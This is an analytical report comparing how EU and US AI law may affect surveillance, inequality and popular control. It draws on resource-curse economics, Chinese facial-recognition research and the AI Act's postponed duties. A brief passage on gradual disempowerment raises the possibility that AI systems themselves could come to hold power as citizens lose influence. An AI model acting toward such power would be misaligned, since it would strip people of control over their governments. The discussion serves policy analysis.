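# AI, surveillance and inequality in the United States and Europe: how far regulation changes the outcome

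## What is being compared and what counts as a dystopian outcome

The European Union regulates artificial intelligence (AI) through a general statute, the AI Act of 2024, which sets duties according to how risky a use of AI is. The United States has no comprehensive federal AI law and relies on older statutes, the courts and the states. Lawyers, economists and political scientists disagree about whether the two societies will face different kinds of problems as AI spreads, and about whether their laws would be the reason.

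"Europe" below means the EU. The United Kingdom, which leaves AI mostly to its existing sector regulators, is a separate case. China is the usual third point of comparison. Mok (2025), in *Is There Still a Brussels Effect for Artificial Intelligence?*, defends grouping the United States, the EU and China together, arguing that they still lead in digital governance.

### Three observable harms

In this report, a dystopian outcome is a lasting state of society with pervasive surveillance, extreme inequality, or loss of popular control over those in power. Any one of these is enough. "Lasting" excludes scandals that a court or an election corrects within a few years.

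Surveillance depends both on how many people an authority or company can identify and follow and on what it does with the information, so head counts alone are misleading. In *The Geopolitics of Digital Regulation*, the Chicago law professor Aziz Huq (2025) cites Minxin Pei's finding that the Chinese state kept about 3.5 of every 1,000 people under surveillance even before digital tools were widely available. Huq adds that the American government also routinely uses face recognition and pattern-finding software. In his account, China differs, "at least for now", in how often the state uses such tools on the whole population for political control.

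The Gini coefficient, a standard measure of inequality, runs from 0, where everyone has the same, to 1, where one person has everything. The labour share, another standard measure, is the part of national income that goes to workers rather than to owners of capital. It matters for AI because software that does people's work can move income from wages to the software's owners. Neither measure has a natural threshold for extreme inequality, so any judgement that inequality is extreme has to be based mainly on the direction of change and how long it lasts.

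Popular control is the hardest to measure. It can be judged by whether an elected body approved a system, whether people can refuse it, and whether they can get its decisions reversed. Mei and Broyde (2025), in *Reclaiming Constitutional Authority of Algorithmic Power*, point out that algorithmic systems already allocate benefits, process immigration claims and assess criminal risk, routinely without a legislature's authorisation. They call these "acts of rule". Popular control matters for companies as much as for states, since a firm that owns the main channel of public debate holds power that no electorate gave it.

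The harms also reinforce one another, as when a government uses commercially collected data for surveillance. Huq notes that the National Security Agency, an American intelligence service, buys people's browsing histories from data brokers, companies that gather and sell personal data.

Governments kept files on people and incomes diverged long before AI. AI changes the cost, because software can do much of the work that once required a clerk for every file or an officer for every camera. *An Evaluation Framework for National AI Regulation* (Prabhakar, R S and colleagues, 2026) reports that the price of getting an answer of a given quality from a model fell by a factor of more than 280 in the two years to late 2024. Worldwide corporate investment in AI reached $252.3 billion in 2024. Private investment that year was $109.1 billion in the United States, $9.3 billion in China and $4.5 billion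 in the United Kingdom.

Those figures cover money and price, and the use of AI has grown in turn. Public agencies use it to detect fraud and allocate resources, and employers use it to screen applicants. *AI Agents Under EU Law* (Nannini, Smith and colleagues, 2026) describes companies deploying AI agents at scale in customer service, recruitment and clinical decision support. An agent is a program that carries out a chain of steps with outside tools, such as email or a payment system, and its actions can take effect before anyone reviews them. Here, a society counts as AI-heavy once AI systems routinely take part in watching people and making decisions about them.

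### Two legal traditions

European data law starts from the rights of the individual. The EU's Charter of Fundamental Rights lists the protection of personal data as a right in itself, separate from the right to private life. Under the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), which has applied since 2018, people can demand to see the data held about them, have it corrected or erased, or object to its use. *The Battle for Digital Supremacy* (2023), a book review, traces the European attachment to privacy partly to the Second World War, when systematic abuse of personal data aided atrocities.

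The EU added a different kind of regulation for AI, the AI Act. Nannini and colleagues explain that it works within the EU's product-safety law, which also covers goods such as toys and machinery. Before putting a high-risk system (one that the Act permits only under strict duties) on the market, the provider must manage its risks, document it, govern its data and provide for human oversight. Lawyers call this ex ante regulation, as opposed to ex post regulation, which works through liability or penalties after harm has happened.

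In Europe, for example, software that ranks job applicants is classed as high-risk because it is used in hiring, regardless of its internal design, and its maker has duties to meet before it is used on any applicant. In the United States, the maker needs no federal approval, but a rejected applicant may sue under discrimination law, a federal agency may investigate under powers that Congress granted for other purposes, and a state may have added its own rules.

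The United States generally follows that pattern. Congress has written privacy statutes for particular kinds of data, such as health and credit records. The Federal Trade Commission acts against unfair and deceptive business practices, and the states supply many of the binding rules on specific uses of AI. Federal restraint predates the present administration. Alondra Nelson, who led work on AI policy in the Biden White House, writes in *Regulating AI in the Evolving Transatlantic Landscape* that even that administration relied mainly on existing laws and on voluntary commitments from 15 leading companies.

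The US Constitution gives Americans strong, long-standing protections against some government uses of AI, but it can also block rules for companies. The Fourth Amendment forbids unreasonable searches by the government and does not restrict private companies. The First Amendment forbids the government from abridging freedom of speech, which limits what legislators may require of companies that publish or arrange other people's words.

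Copyright is a small example of the contrast. *Governing Copyright Responsibly in the Era of Generative AI* (2026) finds that the EU sets copyright rules for AI in advance by statute, while the United States largely leaves the question to courts afterwards. The United Kingdom has deferred a decision until it has more evidence, and China supervises providers through its administration.

Each tradition has its own weakness. Mei and Broyde object that American rights take effect only after the harm is done, and that the person harmed may never have had a chance to refuse. Huq cites the legal scholars Nathalie Smuha and Karen Yeung, who observe that the EU's AI Act relies on companies to judge the risks of their own systems and on standard-setting bodies that industry dominates.

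### Bradford's three models and the objections to them

The best-known account of these differences is Anu Bradford's *Digital Empires* (2024), which describes three models of digital regulation. The American model is market-driven. It protects free speech and incentives to innovate, and the government is expected to intervene mainly for national security. The European model is rights-driven, and the government is responsible for steering the digital economy to protect individuals, democratic institutions and a fair distribution of the gains. The Chinese model is state-driven. The ruling party used technology companies for growth and to surveil their users, then used competition law against the largest of them when they grew too powerful.

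Bradford's claim is about what each government prioritizes by default when its aims conflict. She writes that markets do not always win in the United States and that users' rights do not always prevail in Europe.

Huq accepts that the Chinese model is distinct but thinks the contrast between the American and European models is overdrawn. He argues that the American state was never hands-off, since it paid for much of Silicon Valley's early research and a 2022 law authorised about $39 billion in incentives for chip manufacturing. The EU began as a market, and its founding treaties of the 1950s did not mention individual rights. Bradford herself records that Greece, Hungary and Spain have used spyware against political opponents. Huq also objects that a claim about central tendencies is hard to refute, because its defender can concede every counterexample without giving up the claim.

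Part of this does not address the harms at issue here. A subsidy for chip factories shows an active state, but it does not help a person whose location data a company sells. His evidence on privacy matters more because it concerns whether European rights work in practice. He concludes that American and European privacy law differ in emphasis, not in kind.

Mei and Sag (2025) argue in *The Illusion of Rights-Based AI Regulation* that the language of rights in European law is cover for managing risk and keeping a union of many states stable. If they are right, we would expect European protections to give way where governments see a threat to order, and police use of AI is one place to check this.

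Companies outside Europe often follow European rules everywhere they operate, a pattern Bradford named the Brussels effect. In a separate objection, about legitimacy, Mei and Broyde accuse her of treating this compliance as moral approval of the rules. They note that Meta earns roughly a quarter of its revenue in Europe and has paid heavily for breaching the GDPR, including a record fine of €1.2 billion in May 2023. They see the choice to "obey or pay" as a calculation, whereas legitimate authority, on the view they take from Max Weber, requires the governed to believe that the rule-maker has the right to rule.

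The objection is right that compliance does not show that a rule is legitimate, but it is a doubtful reading of Bradford. Mei and Sag, in a paper that shares an author with the objection, state that her original theory attributed compliance to the size of the European market, not to admiration. The objection also does not settle whether the rules do any good, since they can reduce data collection even when companies comply only because they fear fines. Legitimacy bears on the third harm, which concerns popular control, because people in Brazil or Kenya who live under rules made in Brussels did not elect anyone there.

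### From a law's text to a social outcome

Much of this argument compares statutes. Prabhakar and colleagues score national AI policies by their documents and state that they estimate neither enforcement success nor outcomes. For a law to alter society, its text must begin to apply, an authority must enforce it, and companies and agencies must then change their practices enough to have that effect.

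The GDPR's text is strict, and it has applied since 2018, long enough to follow most of the way from law to practice. Enforcement has been mixed. *Is the Brussels Effect Losing Steam?*, an article from the Washington think tank CEPA, counts more than 2,500 fines by 2026, totalling €6 billion. Huq, citing the campaign group noyb, reports that about 85 per cent of complaints to national authorities were still undecided after five years.

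A fine also does not by itself change a company's conduct. In January 2023 the Irish authority fined Meta €390 million. Two months later Meta announced that it would switch to a different legal basis for processing personal data, which prolonged the dispute.

The GDPR did change firms' conduct somewhat. A 2021 study by Guy Aridor, Yeon-Koo Che and Tobias Salz, which Huq cites, found that firms under the law collected roughly 10 per cent less personal data, but could more easily identify and track the people who remained in it. The amount of data captured does not show whether Europeans as a whole live under less surveillance as a result.

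The AI Act is at an earlier stage of implementation. In July 2026 the Digital Omnibus on AI, an amending regulation, postponed the Act's duties for high-risk systems. Because those duties do not yet apply, they can have affected today's outcomes only where companies changed their conduct in anticipation.

### Why a gap between countries is weak evidence

Suppose that in 2030 the United States is more unequal than Europe and its police use more face recognition. European law would not necessarily be the reason, because the two also differ in wealth, in party politics and in how much their welfare states redistribute. Most of the leading AI companies are also American, so the profits from AI and the political influence they bring go to the United States. Any of these differences could produce the gap. Causation can also run the other way, since a country whose voters already distrust surveillance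 is more likely to pass a law against it.

Europe has fewer large technology companies than the United States. On a 2023 Forbes list of the twenty largest, eleven were American and three were based in the EU. Many people blame strict regulation, but Bradford (2024), in *The False Choice Between Digital Regulation and Innovation*, attributes the shortage to deeper features of the two economies. Europe has many languages and national laws, so a company cannot grow there as Amazon grew by selling English-language books across one huge market. Bradford also points to Europe's shallow capital markets, harsh bankruptcy laws, restrictive immigration policy and rigid labour markets.

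Her list shows that regulation need not explain the gap in company size, but it does not measure how much regulation contributed. The same caution applies to surveillance, where a gap between the United States and Europe would not be enough to show that European law works.

Better evidence comes from comparing changes. A researcher measures something before and after a law takes effect, both where the law applies and where it does not, and subtracts:

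effect = (change where the law applies) − (change where it does not)

In a hypothetical case, the share of apps that send location data to brokers falls from 60 to 45 per cent in a country with a new law, and from 60 to 52 per cent in a country without one. The share fell by 15 points in the country with the law, but the law's estimated effect is 7 points, because the share fell by 8 points in the other country. This method assumes that the share would have changed by the same amount in both countries without the law, which nobody can check directly. Aridor, Che and Salz used this design, which was possible because the GDPR applies in some places and not others.

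According to Bradford, Meta, Google, Apple and Microsoft adopted the GDPR as their global privacy standard, an example of the Brussels effect. Americans therefore received some of the law's protection too, so comparing the United States with Europe will understate the law's effect.

Comparisons within the EU and within the United States help separate the effect of enforcement from the effect of a law's text. EU member states share the text of the GDPR but leave most enforcement to national authorities, so comparing a strict authority with a lax one isolates the effect of enforcement. American states share a constitution and a national economy but write different laws. Illinois has a statute on biometric data, and Colorado passed an AI law in 2024 that resembled the European one in style, so comparing these states with their neighbours comes closer to isolating the effect of the text. The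 state comparisons are still imperfect, because large companies may apply one policy nationwide and states choose their laws for reasons that may also affect the outcome.

These methods work well for outcomes that change quickly and in many places at once, such as the number of trackers on a website. They work much less well for income inequality and popular control, because these change slowly, have many causes, and can be compared across only a handful of countries.

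## Why the same technology could lead countries to different outcomes

Companies sell much the same AI models and surveillance software in Chicago and in Milan. If AI still leaves the two cities in very different conditions, the cause must be differences in things like privacy law, taxes, who owns the AI companies or how honest officials are. Writers disagree about which of these matters most, and about whether the United States or Europe will end up worse off. Some think a country's general institutions will determine the outcome, and that AI law is only a small part of them. Others expect competition to push every country towards the same bad result.

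### The American path: data, ownership and thin redistribution

The case against the American approach starts with *The Age of Surveillance Capitalism* (2019) by Shoshana Zuboff, a Harvard business professor. The book describes how Google began using data left over from running its search engine to predict what people would click on, and advertisers paid for the predictions. More data improved the predictions, so Google had a reason to record more of people's lives, and other companies copied it. Zuboff argues that American law did little to stop this, partly because the security agencies wanted the same data after the September 11 attacks.

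AI makes stored data more valuable because a model can infer an illness or a pregnancy from ordinary purchase records. The income from AI goes first to the people who own the companies. If taxes redistribute little of that income, the owners can preserve the conditions that made them rich by spending some of it on lobbying against privacy law and higher taxes.

*Simulating a Post-Automation Economy* (Wossnig, 2026) examines the economic part of this with a computer model of households, businesses, a government and a foreign sector. In the model, wealth concentrates because some households earn persistently higher returns on their savings than others. With no redistribution, the Gini coefficient for wealth settles at about 0.63 and the richest 1 per cent hold about 24 per cent of all wealth. An income tax that funds a universal basic income (a regular payment to everyone) leaves the Gini near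 that level, while a wealth tax lowers it to about 0.15. No real economy has a wealth Gini near 0.15, so the ranking of the taxes is more credible than the figures. The ranking is relevant to the United States, which taxes income but has no federal tax on net wealth.

The model also supports a reply to the pessimists. Americans own much of American AI, so a future Congress could tax the income from it. On privacy, the companies Zuboff describes collect data in Europe too, and Aridor, Che and Salz attribute only a modest reduction, of about a tenth, to the GDPR.

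A bad outcome in the United States would not be enough to show that weak privacy law and limited redistribution caused it. If they do have this effect, inequality after taxes should rise faster in the United States than in Europe as AI income grows, and American states with strict privacy laws should see less trade in personal data than their neighbours. If neither happens, weak law and limited redistribution are not having the claimed effect.

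### The European path: dependence on imported AI

The best-known warning about Europe's economy is a 2024 report on competitiveness by Mario Draghi, a former president of the European Central Bank. It attributes much of Europe's productivity gap with the United States to weakness in digital technology. Applied to AI, the argument is that European firms adopt the technology late, so productivity grows slowly, and the firms that do adopt it buy it from American or Chinese companies, partly because Europe lacks its own computing capacity. Governments then have less to tax but owe the same pensions and benefits.

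Suppose a German insurer spends €60,000 a year on a claims handler. Taxes take about a third of labour costs in rich countries, according to Wossnig, so roughly €20,000 of this goes to the state. The insurer then replaces the handler with an American AI model that costs €15,000 a year. That money goes abroad, and the €45,000 saved becomes mostly profit, which governments tax more lightly than wages.

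Wossnig models a country in this position, with the United Kingdom as his main example and the EU as another. In his cautious version, AI rent (what the owners of AI earn beyond an ordinary competitive return) is about an eighth of output. This rent goes abroad as licence fees, and foreign owners gradually acquire about 70 per cent of the capital stock. If the rent instead grows with automation, to a quarter or even nearly half of output, their share approaches 100 per cent. Corporate taxes and taxes on robots or computing collect little of this rent, but a levy on AI revenue earned in the country does collect it, as does a tax on licence fees paid abroad.

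The model does not include AI regulation. Its American and European cases differ in one setting, the foreign-owned share of AI. If Wossnig is right about the mechanism, the AI Act can hurt Europe only by changing who owns AI or how fast firms adopt it. The United Kingdom is a useful comparison because it also imports most of its AI but has no AI Act. If British firms adopt AI as slowly as EU firms and Britain loses tax revenue as fast, EU regulation is probably not the reason.

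Some pessimists add that Europe would also get an intrusive state. Their evidence is that European governments keep exceptions for security and have abused such powers, as when Greece, Hungary and Spain used spyware against political opponents. This is the weakest part of the argument, since stagnation does not obviously lead to surveillance. A government short of money might watch benefit claimants more closely to save on payments, but it might also be unable to afford the surveillance systems.

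Jedlička (2026) is more hopeful about Europe. In *Why do we need social singularity?*, a critique of scenarios in which AI gradually brings about catastrophe, he thinks the EU may be better placed to absorb job losses and avoid the resulting social tensions because it has long emphasised workers' rights, social security and cohesion. He does not estimate how much better. In Wossnig's model, however, a state's debt grows explosively if it promises everyone an income on too narrow a tax base. Europe's welfare states could therefore cushion the shock, but probably only if they found a way to tax imported AI.

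If the pessimists are right, a rising share of European GDP will go abroad to pay for AI, tax revenue will weaken, and European businesses will keep adopting AI more slowly than American ones. They would be wrong if European firms adopted AI at the American pace and tax revenue held up.

### Institutions and the resource curse

AI resembles oil in that it can bring in a great deal of money while employing few people. Economists have for decades studied the resource curse, the tendency of countries rich in oil or minerals to grow more slowly than others. Nigeria and Venezuela did badly, but there are large exceptions, such as Botswana and Norway, which did very well.

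Mehlum, Moene and Torvik (2006), in *Institutions and the Resource Curse*, attribute the difference to institutions. In their model, an entrepreneur either produces goods or becomes a "grabber", who lives by diverting resource income, for instance through corruption. R is the country's total resource income, N is the number of entrepreneurs, and π is the profit each makes from production when all of them produce. The quality of institutions, λ, is the resource income a producer receives for every unit a grabber receives. When λ is 0, grabbers take all the resource income, and when λ is 1, they receive no more of it than producers do.

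When everyone produces, each entrepreneur earns π + R/N. Someone who switches to grabbing gives up π and receives R/(λN) instead. Switching does not pay as long as

λ ≥ R / (R + Nπ)

If resource income equals total profits from production, institutions must score at least 0.5 to keep everyone producing. If it is three times as large, they must score at least 0.75. A windfall can therefore raise the threshold above a country's score. In a country below the threshold, extra resource income draws people out of production. Because producers are also one another's customers, each departure lowers the profits of those who remain, and total income ends up lower than it would have been without the windfall.

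The three economists then tested the idea on 87 countries, using average growth in GDP per person from 1965 to 1990. They measured resource wealth by the share of raw-material exports in national income in 1970. Their index of institutions runs from 0 to 1 and averages ratings of the rule of law, the bureaucracy, corruption, and the risk that a government will seize property or break contracts. The regression also accounts for initial income, openness to trade and investment. What was new was an interaction term, the resource share multiplied by the institutional score, which lets the effect of resources depend on institutions:

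effect of resource share on annual growth = −14.34 + 15.40 × institutional quality

Nigeria scored 0.31, which gives an effect of about −9.6, so raising its raw-material exports by 10 per cent of national income would go with annual growth almost one percentage point lower. Norway scored 0.96, which gives an effect of about +0.4, so the same increase would go with growth a negligible 0.04 points higher. The effect changes sign at a score of 14.34/15.40, or about 0.93, and 15 of the 87 countries had institutions good enough to avoid the resource curse.

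The exact threshold is less reliable than the general pattern. When Mehlum and colleagues left out African countries, the interaction term fell to 11.01 and was no longer significant at the 5 per cent level. When they counted only minerals, which are easier to seize than farm produce, it rose to 29.43 and the implied threshold dropped to about 0.60. *The Resource Curse and Its Potential Reversal* (Boschini and colleagues, 2012) builds on this by separating the quality of institutions from how easily a particular resource can be appropriated.

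The United States and the Netherlands both scored 0.98, and West Germany scored 0.96. France and the United Kingdom were at the threshold of 0.93. Italy scored 0.82, Spain 0.76 and Greece 0.55. These ratings are decades old, but if institutions still differ in this way, the gap between Greece and the Netherlands should matter more than the gap between the Netherlands and the United States. Greece and the Netherlands are both under the AI Act. If institutions determine outcomes, the Act should do little to make theirs more alike. If their outcomes converge once the Act's duties apply, and those of comparable places outside the EU do not, AI regulation matters more than this argument implies.

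Norway is the usual example of a country that escaped the resource curse. Its sovereign wealth fund, which invests the state's oil income, holds more than $1.7 trillion, or over $300,000 per person. *The Intelligence Curse*, a series of online essays that likens AI to oil, credits good government for this but quotes a caution from the Norwegian economist Steinar Holden: when Norway found oil, it already had a stable democracy, a capable bureaucracy with little corruption, and a press that watched both. A country cannot easily acquire these after the money arrives.

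One reader of *The Intelligence Curse* objected on LessWrong that Norway and Congo differ in too many ways to show that institutions caused their different outcomes. The objection also applies, less severely, to the regression, because countries with high institutional scores tend to differ from others in ways the economists could not fully control for. *The Intelligence Curse* also describes a closer match, taken from the political scientists Ferdinand Eibl and Steffen Hertog. Oman and Equatorial Guinea each had resource income of slightly more than $8,000 per person between 1995 and 2014, and each had been under the same autocrat since the 1970s. In Oman, child deaths fell from 159 per 1,000 births in 1971 to 9 in 2010. In Equatorial Guinea, infant deaths fell only from 263 to 109. Eibl and Hertog think rulers spend on welfare when they fear revolt. If so, Omanis benefited because they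 were a possible threat to their ruler, which is much less secure than having a vote.

### How far the comparison with oil holds

The regression explains economic growth, not inequality or surveillance. AI could raise growth in every country while inequality and surveillance also increased, and that would be consistent with the regression. The regression does support the narrower idea that the same windfall can have opposite effects in different countries.

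AI is also owned differently from oil. A government can charge for extracting the oil under its territory, whereas a company can hold the rights to an AI model in one country and earn money from it in another. The United States could imitate Norway by taxing its own AI companies and saving the proceeds, but most European governments would have to tax foreign ones.

Two further differences make AI look worse than oil. Oil states still need people to run the wells, the ministries and the army, but AI might eventually do much of that work. Oil also runs out, which gives governments a reason to build up other industries. Saudi Arabia is trying to do this, and *The Intelligence Curse* links that effort to the country's attempts to reform the treatment of women. A government that lived on AI income would have less reason to diversify.

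The United States and the EU's members were democracies before the AI money arrived. According to the essays, a 2019 study by Masi and Ricciuti found that most states became less democratic after discovering oil, but those that were already relatively democratic did not. Another supposed cause of the resource curse, a booming resource sector crowding out manufacturing, also looks doubtful for countries like these. *Is the US Falling Victim to the Resource Curse* (Frankel, 2026) finds no support for it in the experience of the United States, Australia, Chile or Norway.

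### Unrest and facial recognition in China

Mehlum and colleagues treat institutions as given, but their companion paper, *Cursed by Resources or Institutions?* (2006), considers whether resources can also make bad institutions worse, creating a "double resource curse". The best evidence that something similar can happen with AI comes from China. *AI-tocracy* (Beraja, Kao and colleagues, 2023) examines whether local unrest leads the police to buy facial-recognition systems and whether the systems then reduce unrest.

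The researchers matched 9,267 protests, public demands and threats, drawn from a database of news reports for 2014 to 2020, with government purchasing records. When unrest in a prefecture, a unit of local government, rose by one standard deviation (a measure of its usual variation), police purchases of facial recognition rose by about 0.20 standard deviations in the next quarter. Purchases had barely risen before the unrest.

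Something else, such as a local economic shock, might have caused both the unrest and the police software purchases. To address this, the economists used local weather to predict which places would have unrest on days when there was unrest elsewhere in China. A thunderstorm can keep people off the streets but does not by itself give the police a reason to buy software. Unrest predicted from the weather raised purchases by 0.35 to 0.38 standard deviations.

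The study also tested whether the systems reduced unrest. In weather that usually favours unrest, prefectures whose police already owned more facial recognition had less unrest. A stock of facial recognition one standard deviation larger cut the effect of the weather by about a quarter, and a larger stock of both facial recognition and cameras cut it by half. AI bought by banks, hospitals and schools made no detectable difference, which suggests that the cause was policing rather than a generally modern local government. However, the estimate for facial recognition alone is imprecise, and in two of its four versions it is not statistically significant at the usual 5 per cent level.

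The suppliers also benefited. Two years after winning a first police contract in a place with recent unrest, a firm had produced about ten more software products, an increase of 48.6 per cent, including some for commercial customers. Its likelihood of starting to export also tripled. The regime's spending on AI to control people therefore helped pay for better AI, which it could then use for more control.

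Beraja and colleagues do not claim that China's stability depends mainly on AI or that its AI industry depends mainly on repression. All the prefectures are under one regime, so the study cannot test whether courts or elections would interrupt the cycle. The commercial half of the cycle could operate in a democracy, as Beraja and colleagues acknowledge, citing the American military research that helped create the internet. Whether American or European police could use such systems to suppress protest is a separate question that depends on who can stop them.

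### The narrow corridor

In *The Narrow Corridor* (2019), Daron Acemoglu and James Robinson offer a theory of why the same technology could lead countries to different outcomes, based on the power of the state relative to that of society. They call a state that dominates society a despotic Leviathan, after Thomas Hobbes's name for the sovereign state, and one too weak to govern an absent Leviathan. A review from the Cato Institute gives China as an example of the first and Lebanon of the second. In their theory, liberty is possible only in the corridor between the two. In an account published by the Brenthurst Foundation, Acemoglu describes the state in the corridor as strong but "monitored, challenged, and controlled by society".

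Countries can leave the corridor, and those outside it have difficulty entering. Acemoglu told MIT News that the longer a despotic state lasts, the more it reinforces itself, because it weakens the society that might have restrained it. The Chinese purchases are a small, measurable example of this.

Bullock, Hammond and Krier, in *AGI, Governments, and Free Societies* (2025), apply the theory to artificial general intelligence, meaning AI that could do most human intellectual work. They think it could push a free society out of the corridor on either side, through state surveillance or the loss of the state's legitimacy. The American path, as Zuboff's readers describe it, is closer to the second danger because the government can no longer control the companies. An AI law that binds companies but exempts the security services would help with the second danger but do little about state surveillance.

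The theory helps identify what a given law protects against. It is harder to test, because one can place almost any country on the chart once its outcome is known. To predict anything with it, researchers would have to measure the powers of police, companies, courts and voters before AI changed them.

### Why the paths might converge

Everything so far assumes that good institutions can survive the spread of AI. Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues (2025) doubt this in *Gradual Disempowerment*, arguing that governments serve their citizens partly because of elections and partly because they depend on those citizens for taxes, soldiers and officials. That dependence gives governments reasons to educate people and avoid provoking them. If AI does the work that citizens now do, those reasons weaken, even if nobody seizes power and elections continue.

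Competition then spreads the effect. A company that keeps people in charge of its decisions may lose business to one that lets AI decide faster, and a country that holds back on AI may fall behind its rivals. In that case, strict regulation would make Europe poorer or weaker until Europe gave it up, so it would not protect Europe for long.

*The Intelligence Curse* makes a similar argument but predicts that power will go to the people and companies that own AI, whereas Kulveit and colleagues also consider the possibility that the AI systems themselves might hold it. *Position: Token Taxes Can Mitigate AI's Economic Risks* (2026) proposes that governments pass a tax on AI use now, while they still have reasons to care about their citizens. As evidence, it says that most people in oil states such as Saudi Arabia and Oman live in abject poverty, which is hard to reconcile with Oman's record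 on child mortality.

Under the resource-curse model, this argument could be true even if institutions decide the outcome today. Mehlum and colleagues did not write about AI, but in their formula the required quality of institutions rises with the income open to grabbing. If AI income grew to nine times the profits from ordinary production, institutions would have to score 0.9, and at 99 times, 0.99. Countries with good institutions would meet the requirement for longer than others, but eventually almost no country's institutions would be good enough.

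It is unclear how much governments really depend on working citizens. Retired people do little paid work, yet American and European governments spend heavily on them, in large part because they vote. Kulveit and colleagues could answer that voting has only ever existed in states that also needed most of their people. That is true, so historical evidence cannot resolve the question.

Jedlička objects that the people in these scenarios hardly resist. English textile workers broke machines in 1811 and 1812, as did farm labourers in the 1830s, and American screenwriters went on strike in 2023 for limits on AI. Many of the workers now at risk are skilled professionals, who may be better at organising. He concedes that the early revolts often had only a short-lived direct impact, and the Chinese evidence suggests that facial recognition can make protest even harder. But people can also resist through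 unions, courts and elections, which differ between countries. He therefore expects the United States, the EU and China, whose institutions he calls largely incompatible, to keep developing differently.

According to the essays, the intelligence curse is taking hold when other countries' revenues resemble those of Norway and Saudi Arabia, where oil supplied about 30 per cent and 75 per cent of government revenue in 2022. Corporate taxes supplied 11.5 per cent in the average OECD country that year. By this standard Norway is already cursed, although the essays call it a "resource miracle". A better test would also look at how governments spend the money. If the argument is right, public spending on schools and welfare should fall as AI companies pay a larger share of taxes, under strict AI laws as well as lax ones.

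The arguments can be partly true together, but they disagree about where the largest differences should appear.

| Argument | What it predicts | What would count against it |
|---|---|---|
| The American path is worse | As AI income grows, inequality after taxes rises faster in the United States than in Europe, and data sales are higher in states with weak privacy law | The transatlantic gap stays the same, and strict and lax states trade similar amounts of data |
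| The European path is worse | Europe adopts AI more slowly, pays a growing share of GDP for foreign AI and loses tax revenue | European firms adopt AI at the American pace and tax revenue holds up |
| Institutions decide | Outcomes follow earlier scores for corruption and the rule of law, with large gaps between EU members despite the shared AI Act | Weak and strong EU members converge after the Act's duties apply, while comparable places outside the EU do not |
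| The paths converge | Where AI companies supply more of the revenue, spending on citizens and their political influence fall, whatever the AI law | Citizens keep their influence and public services in countries that live largely on AI income, or the decline occurs only under lax laws |

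## European and American rules for AI, and how much is in force

The AI Act can bring Greece and the Netherlands closer together, or protect people from bad automated decisions, only if the relevant parts of it apply. The EU adopted the Act in 2024 with staggered starting dates, and in July 2026 it postponed the most demanding parts. The United States has adopted far less AI law, and its federal government has spent the past year trying to get rid of some of the states' AI laws.

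### What the AI Act requires

The EU's AI Act mostly regulates uses of AI. The European Commission's *AI Act*, an official guide to the law, describes four levels of risk. The law bans some uses, permits high-risk uses under strict duties, requires transparency about others, and sets no rules for the rest.

The EU's AI Act has banned eight uses of AI since 2 February 2025. Companies may not use AI to manipulate people in harmful ways or to exploit their vulnerabilities. The Act also bans social scoring, which means rating people on their behaviour and treating them worse as a result, and collecting faces indiscriminately from the internet or security cameras to build a recognition database. Employers and schools may not use AI to read emotions. The other bans cover predicting whether an individual will commit a crime, using biometric data to infer certain protected characteristics, and, with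 exceptions, live facial recognition by police in public places.

The European Parliament and Council's *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026) added a ban on AI that makes child sexual abuse material, or realistic intimate images of identifiable people without their consent. The ban has applied since 2 December 2026. A company breaks it by selling a tool made for this purpose, or a general image generator that foreseeably and repeatedly produces such material because it lacks reasonable safeguards. A user breaks it only by using AI for that purpose.

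An AI system can count as high-risk under the Act if it is used for a purpose listed in Annex III, such as hiring, education, credit or law enforcement. It can also count as high-risk if people's safety depends on it and it is part of a product that already needs outside safety approval, such as certain medical devices.

Companies do much of the checking themselves. Among the listed high-risk uses, only biometric systems can need an outside assessor, so the maker of a hiring program assesses its own compliance. A maker can also avoid the high-risk duties if it concludes that its system poses no significant risk, even for a listed use. It must then document its reasoning and register the system in an EU database.

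None of the high-risk duties apply yet. Those for the listed uses will start on 2 December 2027 instead of 2 August 2026, and those for AI in products will start on 2 August 2028 instead of 2 August 2027.

Even then, the high-risk duties will not apply to a system already on the market unless its maker significantly changes the design. Selling one copy before the starting date also exempts later copies of the same model. Suppose a company in Lyon sells its first CV-ranking program in November 2027. It could still sell the same program to private employers in 2029 without meeting the duties. Software makers update their products often, so how much this exemption matters will depend on what counts as a significant change. For systems meant for public authorities, the exemption ends on 2 August 2030. Until then, a welfare office could keep using an old fraud detector that has never met the duties.

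The transparency duties are further along. According to National Law Review's *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force* (2026), since 2 August 2026 companies have had to tell people when they are dealing with an AI system, label deepfakes, and notify anyone exposed to emotion recognition. Makers of AI that generates text, images or sound must also mark its output in a form that software can detect. Generators already on the market had until 2 December to comply with the marking rule. Separate duties have applied since August 2025 to general-purpose AI models, which are used in chatbots and many other products.

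### Who enforces it

The Act divides enforcement between the European Commission and the member states. The Commission's AI Office supervises general-purpose models. The Omnibus also gave it sole responsibility for most systems that a company builds on its own model, and for AI inside the largest online platforms and search engines. National authorities supervise most other systems. For example, the AI Office is responsible for a chatbot that OpenAI builds on its own model, but the Spanish authority is responsible for a hiring program that a Spanish firm builds on the same model.

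Central enforcement by the AI Office matters because national enforcement of the GDPR has been slow and uneven. A central office avoids the problem of one country being lenient with a company that employs many people there. When a national authority asks the AI Office to act on a system, the Office has four months to say whether it will.

To oversee these systems, the Office's inspectors can enter business premises, copy records and seal rooms, with a judge's approval where national law requires it. If a company refuses to cooperate, the Office can impose a penalty of up to 5 per cent of average daily turnover for each day of refusal. For a company with worldwide sales of €3.65 billion a year, or €10 million a day, that is up to €500,000 a day. The Omnibus says the Commission should give the Office enough staff and money for this work but does not set an amount.

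### Why the EU postponed the high-risk duties

The official explanation is that companies lacked the technical standards they needed to comply. The Act states its duties in general terms, for example that a high-risk system must be accurate and robust. A standard turns such a duty into a procedure that engineers can follow, and the authorities presume that a company following the standard complies with the duty.

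The Commission asked the two main European standards bodies for these standards in May 2023, according to the European Parliament's *AI Act* (2025), a timeline that its research service updates. The standards bodies missed deadlines in April and August 2025. They published one standard, on quality management, in October 2026 and were still working on the others. Member states were also late setting up their national authorities. Under the old timetable, companies would have had to comply from August 2026 without standards and, in some countries, without an authority to answer their questions.

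Mondaq's *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026) reports that negotiators had expected a deal in late April but disagreed over AI in products that already have their own safety rules. The Omnibus, which changed the start date for the high-risk duties, entered into force on 27 July, six days before those duties were due to begin.

The other reading is that the EU retreated under pressure from industry. The best evidence is that the Omnibus also weakened rules that did not depend on the missing standards. Since February 2025, companies had been required to ensure that staff who work with AI understand it well enough. Now they only have to take measures that support this understanding. The reasons given in the Omnibus are the burden on companies, particularly smaller ones, and "experience shared by stakeholders". The Omnibus also reduced the information that companies must register when they decide that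 a system in a listed use is not high-risk.

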